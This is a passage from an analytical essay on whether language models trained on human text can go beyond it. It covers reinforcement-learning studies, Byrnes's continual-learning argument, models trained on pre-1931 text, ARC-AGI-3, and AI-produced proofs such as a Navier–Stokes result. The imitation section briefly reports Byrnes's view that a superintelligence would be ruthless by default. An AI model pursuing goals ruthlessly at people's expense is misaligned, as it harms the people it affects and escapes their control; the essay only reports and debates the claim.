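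Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The software writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and has the model write a new ending from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable each version is, with the probabilities raised to the fourth power, and repeats this several times for each part of the answer. It needs no training and no checker, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the accuracy of a single final answer was:

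| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone produced two-thirds of the improvement on MATH500. Like voting among imitators, both methods bring out an answer the base model already favours and filter out scattered mistakes. But the reinforcement learning in this comparison was a modest run on one set of mathematics problems, so it isn't surprising that it helped less with programming. For another model, the same kind of run lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. The results show that clever sampling can replace a small amount of reinforcement learning, but not that it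 could replace what leading developers do.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the difference inside the models. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a pattern of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, made it more likely to write such a sentence. They then had the base model write answers, using the trained model's activity to determine which pattern to add and when.

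For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, intervening on just 5% to 12% of the base model's tokens recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the trained one. For four models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the intervention recovered 11%. Intervening with random patterns made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's solutions can teach it new ones.

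Results varied widely around the 76% average. On MATH500, the method recovered 95% of the gap for the smallest model but only 60% for the largest, whose score rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the trained model. On a second set of mathematics problems, it recovered about half the gap for the two larger models. Some of the remainder may be skill that reinforcement learning added, or the patterns may be too crude to capture everything. The experiment also used the trained model throughout to decide when to intervene, so it doesn't show that a base model could reason this well by itself.

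Leading developers also don't usually train on rewards alone. QwQ-32B, which was trained first on demonstrations and then on rewards, is closer to their usual practice, and the method recovered only about 20% for that model. This could mean that combining the two kinds of training teaches new skills, but those skills might come from the demonstrations.

### Experiments that report new abilities

Several groups have tried to train models to do more than the base model can, but early attempts often stalled. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), accuracy became hard to improve after several hundred steps, and the researchers suspected that the base model explored too narrowly.

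NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer training run, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model's answers varied, the researchers penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. They periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one so that the penalty didn't tie the model to its starting point. They also skipped problems that the model always solved or always failed. Single-attempt scores improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

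These scores alone don't show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at using those it already had. NVIDIA researchers claimed that it can gain new ones in a related paper on the method, which they call ProRL, for prolonged reinforcement learning. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. If that result holds up, reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so some of the abilities that appeared after training may have come from R1.

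The large gain on puzzles is plausibly due to their partial credit. The programming problems also gave partial credit, since the reward was the share of tests passed. If eight programs all fail but one passes three tests out of ten, training can still reinforce that one. Partial credit is hard to define for a proof or a business decision, so it may not help much with the tasks that matter most for superintelligence.

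*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems too. One model invents short programming tasks and then solves them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer checks the answers by running the code. The model earns a reward for each correct solution and also for inventing useful tasks. The reward for inventing a task is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, but tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. A task that it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875.

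A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved by 10.9 points on mathematics, and a version specialised in code improved by 15.2, although neither practised any mathematics. Averaged across mathematics and programming, the system scored 1.8 points higher than earlier systems trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can continue without new human examples.

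The result from Zhao and colleagues doesn't show that human data was unnecessary, because they started from pretrained models. The improvement also grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion, so this kind of training seems to work better when it starts from a better imitator. And because tasks that the model never solves earn no reward, the system can move to harder tasks only in small steps. Four of the researchers had also worked on Yue's study, and evidently didn't see the limits they found there as a reason to give up on reinforcement learning.

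Cai and colleagues produced the clearest large-k result of 2026 by combining reinforcement learning with a very small amount of teaching. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those near or just past the limit of its ability. Another model then wrote solutions to 20 of those problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the first model on the solutions before going back to ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times.

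Combining reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher raised pass@256 on competition mathematics by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The test problems were different from the ones taught, so the models had learned something they could apply to new problems. But part of what they learned came from imitating the teacher, so the experiment shows how well the two methods can work together and is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning could discover alone.

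### Reliability can become new ability

Most of these results are compatible. When a model already trained on a lot of mathematics gets a few hundred steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it mostly becomes more reliable at using methods it already had. Models have gone beyond the starting model's range when training kept their answers varied for much longer or brought in solutions from another model. Yue and colleagues blame current methods for the limit they found and don't claim it is permanent. They call for better exploration and for training in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again.

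The rest of the disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still solve it once in 10,000 attempts. If training raises that chance to 50%, one can say that it amplified an existing ability or that it created a usable one. The second description seems better for most purposes. In a benchmark, someone already has the answer and can pick out the one success, but when a scientific question is open and there is no reliable checker, a correct answer among 10,000 wrong ones is of very little use.

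Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which must be right. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish in 36% of attempts. Both models can do each step, but in practice only the second can complete the task. So even if reinforcement learning only improves reliability on short problems, it could still take a model far beyond its base model on long ones.

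Chaining known steps reliably will not help, however, if the task needs an idea the model has essentially no chance of producing. Nearly all the models in these studies had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests were short problems with known answers, so the studies can't show whether much larger training runs would produce such ideas often enough to reward them.

### How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

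The share of computing power that goes into reinforcement learning is hard to determine for the strongest models, because the available figures come from developers, count different things, and have not been independently audited. The K2 Team reports that pretraining takes most of the computing power. DeepSeek said in late 2025 that post-training, which includes stages other than reinforcement learning, had used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining for its V3.2 model. xAI made the largest claim, saying when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining.

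This trend may make the 2025 studies less informative. A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, so papers from before that growth may soon stop being relevant. The commenter gave no figures, but the objection is reasonable, because small runs that mostly sharpen a base model are poor evidence about runs hundreds or thousands of times larger.

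Even if reinforcement learning used a large share of the computing power, it wouldn't necessarily account for an equally large share of the model's ability. Pretraining scores the model on every token, while a right-or-wrong reward gives a single score for a whole answer, which could run to 16,384 tokens in Yue and colleagues' tests. Much of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts that teach the model little. But that single score measures whether the answer worked, which pretraining never does. To determine how much each kind of training contributes, researchers would have to run tests like those of Yue and Venhoff on successive generations of large models, and outsiders can't do this when companies keep their base models private.

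### Is it still a route through imitation?

Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, and Venhoff and colleagues to support his view that language models get their abilities from imitation. He argues that if this stays true, they will never reach superintelligence, and another paradigm will. If someone instead gets them to "rocket arbitrarily far past human training data", he says, their power will come from consequentialism, his term for searching for actions that achieve a goal, rather than from imitation. He says it hardly matters for his argument which of these happens, because he thinks a superintelligence would be ruthless by default either way.

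A superintelligence built by training language models with reinforcement learning would still have needed imitation, because the model's first correct answers, the ones that training can reward, come from what it learned from human text. AlphaStar needed recorded human games in the same way. Byrnes would still be right, though, that imitation alone had not been enough.

The two descriptions can both be true, since one is about where a system started and the other is about what makes it powerful. The same commenter suggested that a more optimistic reader would expect such a system to keep humanlike goals because it started by imitating humans. Byrnes replied that the influence of pretraining "would get diluted away" as the system continued to learn from its own results.

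The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the word "never". The three papers support a claim about where the abilities of certain models came from in 2025. They don't show that later training must stay within the same range, and the NVIDIA and Cai results are early evidence that it need not. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that it isn't clear. It notes that people used to say language models could think only in a single pass, a limit researchers have since worked around by having models write long chains of reasoning and then review them.

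Developers could also shift gradually from imitation to rewards as the main source of a model's abilities. Each new model might get a little more of its ability from rewards and a little less from human text, while keeping the same basic design and still starting with next-token prediction. People could then disagree for years about whether this counted as a new paradigm.

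## Can a model trained on human records learn new fields as people do?

A language model's weights stop changing when its developers finish training it, whether they used imitation, rewards or both, while a person who takes up a new field keeps changing for years. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation can't close this gap, because a model that copies learners does not become a learner itself. He asked readers not to conclude that language models can't possibly scale to superintelligence. But a superintelligence would have to develop new sciences, and if Byrnes is right, it would need a way of learning that it could not get by imitating people.

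### Copying a learner

Byrnes starts from systems that plainly do learn, such as AlphaZero, the human brain, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that taught itself to play Atari games. Each has a way of choosing the next action and a rule for permanently changing its own weights (in the brain, roughly, the strengths of connections). If θₜ stands for the weights after t updates, eₜ for the latest experience and U for the update rule, then

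θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, eₜ)

Every update starts from the result of the one before. Over millions of updates, the learner can build new skills on earlier ones and find strategies that nobody showed it.

Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as it learns Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. The training data covers the Q-network's play from its first random moves through a million updates. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it continues playing on its own. To keep matching the Q-network, the transformer would have to work out what the Q-network's weights would have become after each further update, using only its own activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing its input.

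Byrnes expects this imitator to reproduce the kind of play in the record. He doesn't expect it to keep improving for another 10 million moves until it plays far better than its teacher ever did, even if all those moves fit into its input.

An ideal imitator would succeed by searching every program that could have produced the record, eventually finding the deep Q-network's own code, and running it, but this requires unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches only the possible settings of its own weights, so it produces the fixed network that comes closest to matching the record. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, which is no longer imitation learning.

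He thinks the same holds for people, so he expected a model trained on students' diaries to pick up category theory but not the process of learning it. He also doesn't think such a model could imitate someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the data.

Several commenters replied that the argument is about transformers with frozen weights and has little to do with imitation. This seems right, because the argument doesn't depend on how the weights were trained, and Byrnes extends its conclusion to models trained with verifiable rewards. If the argument is correct, the reinforcement learning that developers now use wouldn't remove the limit, but changing the system so that it keeps learning might.

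### How much learning fits into a fixed network

A network can do some learning in its activations while its weights stay fixed. Johannes von Oswald and co-authors showed in 2022 that one simplified attention layer can perform the equivalent of one step of gradient descent, the method of small corrections used to train nearly all neural networks.

Take the problem of finding w in the rule y = wx from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The answer is w = 2. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 times the sum of x(y − wx) over the examples:

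| Step | Amount added | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 × (1×0.5 + 2×1) = 0.25 | 1.75 |

After the first step, the prediction for a new x is 0.1 × (2×1×x + 4×2×x). This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how strongly its example matches the new one. Attention layers can compute this kind of sum, and a stack of them can carry out several steps. But a network gets only about as many steps as it has layers. GPT-3 had 96 layers, compared with the million updates in the Atari example. Byrnes accepts the result and says it is why a model might reproduce what human geniuses could work out in a minute but not what they could work out in a century.

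Whether a network can imitate a learner also depends on how much the learner has to remember. One commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The network was trained on runs of 50 pulls but kept learning up to the hundredth. The method has to remember only how often it has tried each machine and what each has paid on average, so the imitator could easily hold this in its activations. To imitate how a game-playing network learns, an imitator would have to keep track of all that network's weights.

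In 2022, Michael Laskin and co-authors at DeepMind tested a method they called algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents improving at many related tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the long history before it. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer's scores rose from one attempt to the next while its weights stayed fixed.

The doubts concern how similar and simple the tasks were. In one, an agent moves around a dark room of nine by nine squares and earns a reward at a hidden goal, and each new task only moves the goal. A model can do well by searching until it gets a reward and then returning to the same square, a strategy that is useful for one family of puzzles but far from a general learning algorithm.

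Byrnes proposed a better test, in which researchers would cut off the teacher's record well before the teacher stopped improving and see whether the student went on to outperform everything in the record. A commenter thought a later paper had shown this, since its student improved much faster than its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the student had also trained on later games, in which the teacher played better, and the commenter agreed that he had misread the graph.

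The same commenter pointed to OmniRL, another system, which trained on randomly generated tasks and then adapted to benchmark tasks unlike them. He acknowledged that it did no better than good conventional agents trained directly on the benchmark tasks. OmniRL is probably the best evidence in the exchange that a fixed network can acquire a learning procedure that works on new problems, but the problems were small.

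### The sealed data centre and the missing linear algebra

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes thinks that if the data centre held human geniuses, sealed off from the world for 100 years with a virtual reality to live in, they would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think language models with fixed weights could do this, however long their inputs, though Amodei had suggested that longer inputs might be enough.

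One reader objected that people also depend on data, and that babies in a sealed box wouldn't learn to speak. This is true, but Byrnes's geniuses would start out educated, as the models would start out trained.

Byrnes's second thought experiment could be carried out. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. After training, they would put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. Linear algebra consists of dozens of concepts explained in terms of one another, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, so a reader who knows none of them would understand almost no sentence in a textbook. He doesn't think it would help to add the notes that mathematicians such as Arthur Cayley made while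 inventing the subject.

Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes offers indirect evidence, including that developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts, and that models struggle with large private codebases unlike anything on the Internet. These observations are consistent with his view but also with others. For example, developers would pay for training data even if models learned well from their inputs, because putting a library into every request is expensive.

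A commenter worried that ten years ago Byrnes's argument would have seemed to rule out models doing programming tasks that take people eight hours, since these also involve some learning, such as finding one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but his reply makes success on ordinary tasks weak evidence against his argument, so only tests that deliberately withhold knowledge from the model can settle the question.

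### Does written reasoning remove the limit?

Byrnes attributes the expected failure to a limit on serial steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. In a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers, so if all these ideas are new to the network, it has to build each one on the layers below and may run out of layers.

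The most detailed reply came from a commenter who agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but pointed out that the limit applies to a single pass through the network. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer can then use a conclusion that took every layer to reach. A model could work out what a matrix does, write itself an explanation, and start from that explanation next time. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that are useful in later passes, and the model could write several and consult whichever helped most.

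Byrnes answered that the notes are only more text. The model's weights stay the same, so it processes the textbook and the notes anew on every pass, and if the textbook already explains matrices well, another explanation won't help. Taking notes helps a human student because her brain changes as she writes them. If she had her finished notebook before starting the course, it would save her little of the work.

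A third participant asked about the activations that a model stores for earlier tokens, which let later tokens reuse earlier work. This reuse is limited because a layer's stored results can reach only higher layers. Information from the top of the network can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 250,000, each token can carry at most 18 bits, a tiny part of what the network computed before choosing it, though thousands of tokens could together carry a great deal.

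Neither side proved its case. Byrnes concedes that a model with enough scratch space can in principle carry out any computation, so written reasoning removes the strict limit on serial steps. He still claims that no text could explain eigenvectors well enough for a model new to linear algebra to use them within a single pass. That is an empirical guess about how far explanations can compress an idea. Models can already use the rules of an invented card game from their input, but those rules don't involve forty layers of concepts, each building on the last. Byrnes's opponent ended a little less confident than he began, and allowed that developers might need purpose-built learning methods. Byrnes's argument gives good reason to expect that learning a deep subject through notes would be slow and wasteful, but much weaker reason to think it impossible.

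### Models trained only on old text

One rough test is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, so that everything discovered later is new to it. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has proposed training one on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier isn't enough because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, this does not reliably remove what it learned from later text.

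The largest such model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a test close to Byrnes's thought experiment. They put a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, into the input and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. Talkie and smaller models of the same kind solved some of the problems, although no digital computer existed when their training text was written. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive-looking success, the input contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it, which meant changing one plus sign to a minus.

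Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had some grasp of inverse functions, and report that scores rise slowly but steadily with scale. The result seems to favour Byrnes so far, because the models did little more than adapt the material they were given. But they had only a handful of examples to learn from, and nothing as thorough as a textbook.

Attempts at physics have gone worse. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in Nature, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, close to the idea of light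 quanta. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the style of old physics books.

These failures would be more informative if the models were stronger. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several of them on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On the harder set, talkie got 35.6% right and their own 1913 model got 27.9%, while a modern model less than a third of talkie's size got 51.6%. A model that can barely answer school science questions was unlikely to find general relativity, however well or badly imitation works.

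Success would be hard to interpret too, because later facts leak into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, can name the American president of 1936 and give some information about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than those of 2026. Removing one subject from a modern training set, as Byrnes suggests, would allow a much stronger model, but a subject like linear algebra is used so widely in physics, statistics and computing that it would be difficult to filter out.

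Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives a different reason to expect failure. He distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation, from deduction, which draws conclusions from known rules, and induction, which finds a rule in many cases. He argues that general relativity required abduction because Einstein had too little data for induction and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. He thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have proved their consequences, but is "structurally incapable" of supplying the assumptions itself. This is a position paper, and one historical case can't establish that language models are structurally incapable of abduction.

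张 also describes a study in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but the law of gravity it had in effect picked up differed from one system to the next and was wrong each time. Fixed weights can't explain this failure, because the model could have learned the law during training. Training on prediction rewarded a patchwork of rules and didn't lead to the one simple law behind the orbits.

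### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures learning on a much smaller scale. It puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve every game. The best of the leading models scored 0.50% at release, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in the foundation's July report, *Claude Opus 5*. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

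The two scores came on the same day but from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The lower score is the fair one for comparison because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The higher score comes from a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. A long game produces more text than a model can usefully keep in context, and these features control what is kept, condensed or dropped. The same model scored 37 points higher with them, which suggests that much of what had held it back was losing track of what it had already found out.

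This is evidence against the broad claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn unfamiliar things. Some of the rise since March may reflect training on similar games, but the model still had to work out each new one from its input. The result doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, which concerns much longer learning. A game whose rules people can work out without instructions involves far less to learn than a field of mathematics, and better management of the context can preserve a discovery without giving the model concepts it was unable to form. The test doesn't show how far the success extends to deeper subjects.

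### Ways to keep a model learning

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers mostly treat continual learning as a problem of managing context. The simplest method is to let the model write notes and read them in later sessions. Most chat assistants now do something like this, and programming agents keep files of instructions that they can revise. In a related method, compaction, the model summarises its work when its input is nearly full and continues from the summary.

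Notes can also mislead a model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about an apple when it was irrelevant to the conversation, while Claude ignored it. The post predicts that note-based methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. This prediction is compatible with Byrnes's view. He compares a model with a good database to a man from 30,000 BC who has 1,000 textbooks and orders to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man would need years of study before the books were any use to him.

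Longer inputs keep information that summarising would lose, but the computation they need grows faster than their length. One commenter estimated that 10 million tokens would hold about a year of speech by someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher. A century would take a billion tokens. Because standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, that 100-fold increase in length would require about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

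The remaining approach is to change the weights. For decades, the main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task ruins its performance on old ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that the problem has become less serious because large pretrained networks forget much less than small ones. Companies do update models in use. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has retrained its Composer model on data from real sessions as often as every five hours. It is harder to decide what a model should learn from a session, because most sessions have no clear sign of what went right.

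Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, makes the update almost instant. LoRA adjusts a network efficiently by adding a small correction to each large table of weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers, but a correction built from two thin tables, each 4,096 by 8, needs only 65,536. Developers normally find those numbers by further training. Sakana trained a second network that takes a document and produces them directly, so the model can use the document's contents without having the document in its input.

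Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. One reason to share his doubt is that the second network is trained by context distillation, which means it learns to reproduce how the model behaves with the document in its input. If the model can't correctly apply a linear algebra textbook in its input, copying that behaviour into the weights will preserve the errors.

A model has a better chance of learning a new field one chapter at a time. It might learn about matrices from its input, absorb that understanding into its weights, and then read about matrix multiplication already familiar with matrices. Each round would need only a few new serial steps. A commenter proposed roughly this, and it would avoid the limit Byrnes describes. Byrnes predicts that language models in a closed loop still won't develop useful new concepts and absorb them into their own weights. Another commenter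 cited a recent mathematics system as a reason to think they might. Byrnes replied that the system relied on a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one, but he said that time would tell.

Some people at the leading companies expect continual learning to be solved soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei's view that it is probably "not as difficult as it seems" and a prediction by Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. With three months of the year left, no published method comes close to what Byrnes means by the term. The essay on continual learning suggests that notes, retrieval and distillation might together be enough, with cost as the main obstacle, but also that a more fundamental change may be needed. It adds that a model may reach new insights even if it learns less efficiently than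 a mathematician.

### Would it still be an imitator?

Byrnes says that if such a system worked, its continual learning would come from the code that gathers data and updates the weights, not from imitation. By the strict definition, though, a model is still imitating people when it updates its weights by predicting the text of a new textbook, but not when it trains on its own successful attempts. Context distillation falls in between, because the model learns to imitate the outputs it produces when it has more information in its context.

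A slower kind of continual learning already exists. Developers release a new model every few months, trained on recent text that includes new discoveries and on data from the use of earlier models. One commenter suggested treating the whole line of models as the learner. In that sense, ChatGPT has learned over the years which of its habits annoy people. But people write most of the new science in the training data and decide what each model should learn from, and in the sealed data centre no one would do either.

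Those people might not be needed for long if AI research requires few new concepts. The commenter who defended written reasoning thinks this is likely, because machine learning, statistics and related engineering already have well-developed ideas, and many improvements can still be found by combining them. A language model that could never learn a new field by itself might then still help invent the learning algorithm that Byrnes expects to replace it.

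## What have these systems done that no person had done?

By November 2026, AI systems built on language models had settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, and in one case for 167 years. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics because software can check a proof before anyone understands it. Mathematicians mostly use Lean for this, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem.

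### Open problems on a fixed budget

Companies that announce a solution rarely reveal how many other problems their system failed to solve, how much they spent, or how much their staff helped. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) avoids these gaps by giving every model the same 68 conjectures under the same conditions. Most come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for the number of problems he posed. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting among those still open in August 2026. He judged that a person's solution to any of them would merit publication in a high-level journal.

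Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It has no internet access and no human help, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. The other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

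| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

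The conjecture about subsets dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 are examples, and the second has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had a maximum of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some large enough set has a maximum below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

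Nobody steered these attempts, and the training data could not have contained a finished solution because none existed. Astra solved both of the benchmark conjectures every time it tried, so luck doesn't explain those successes. But its range was narrow, and it solved none of the 56 remaining conjectures that it was tested on again, in 172 repeat attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

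Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark's 68 problems, lists 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a large release of papers by OpenAI, which used a stronger model and did not follow the benchmark's rules.

### Navier–Stokes

That model had first attracted attention in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can speed up without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can do this if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

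About 10,000 agents, copies of the model that could run code and message each other, worked on the problem in parallel. They found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began and wrote about 130 billion tokens in that time. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

OpenAI's staff did much to direct the agents. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other projects and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper credits the proof to mathematicians and AI models working together.

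The main idea came from people outside the project. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a flow that blows up by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers. But combining the layers made the outside force irregular. The agents found a way to keep the force smooth, as the prize problem requires.

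Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using the same approach with help from several companies' models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. This matters to the question of imitation because the model might have learned part of the approach from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

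Later checks raised questions about the result but did not overturn it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two solutions. Scientific American reports that the proof answers the official question as written, but some experts consider the outside force a loophole.

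### The papers of October 2026

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. That comes to about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

People seem to have contributed much less here. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes a fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that this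 claim should be considered unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Only 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and later coverage. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that its own audit found the error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Engadget called the results "confirmed" by an advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports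 that the group has not endorsed them. The latter account fits better with OpenAI's warning that the unformalised papers may contain mistakes.

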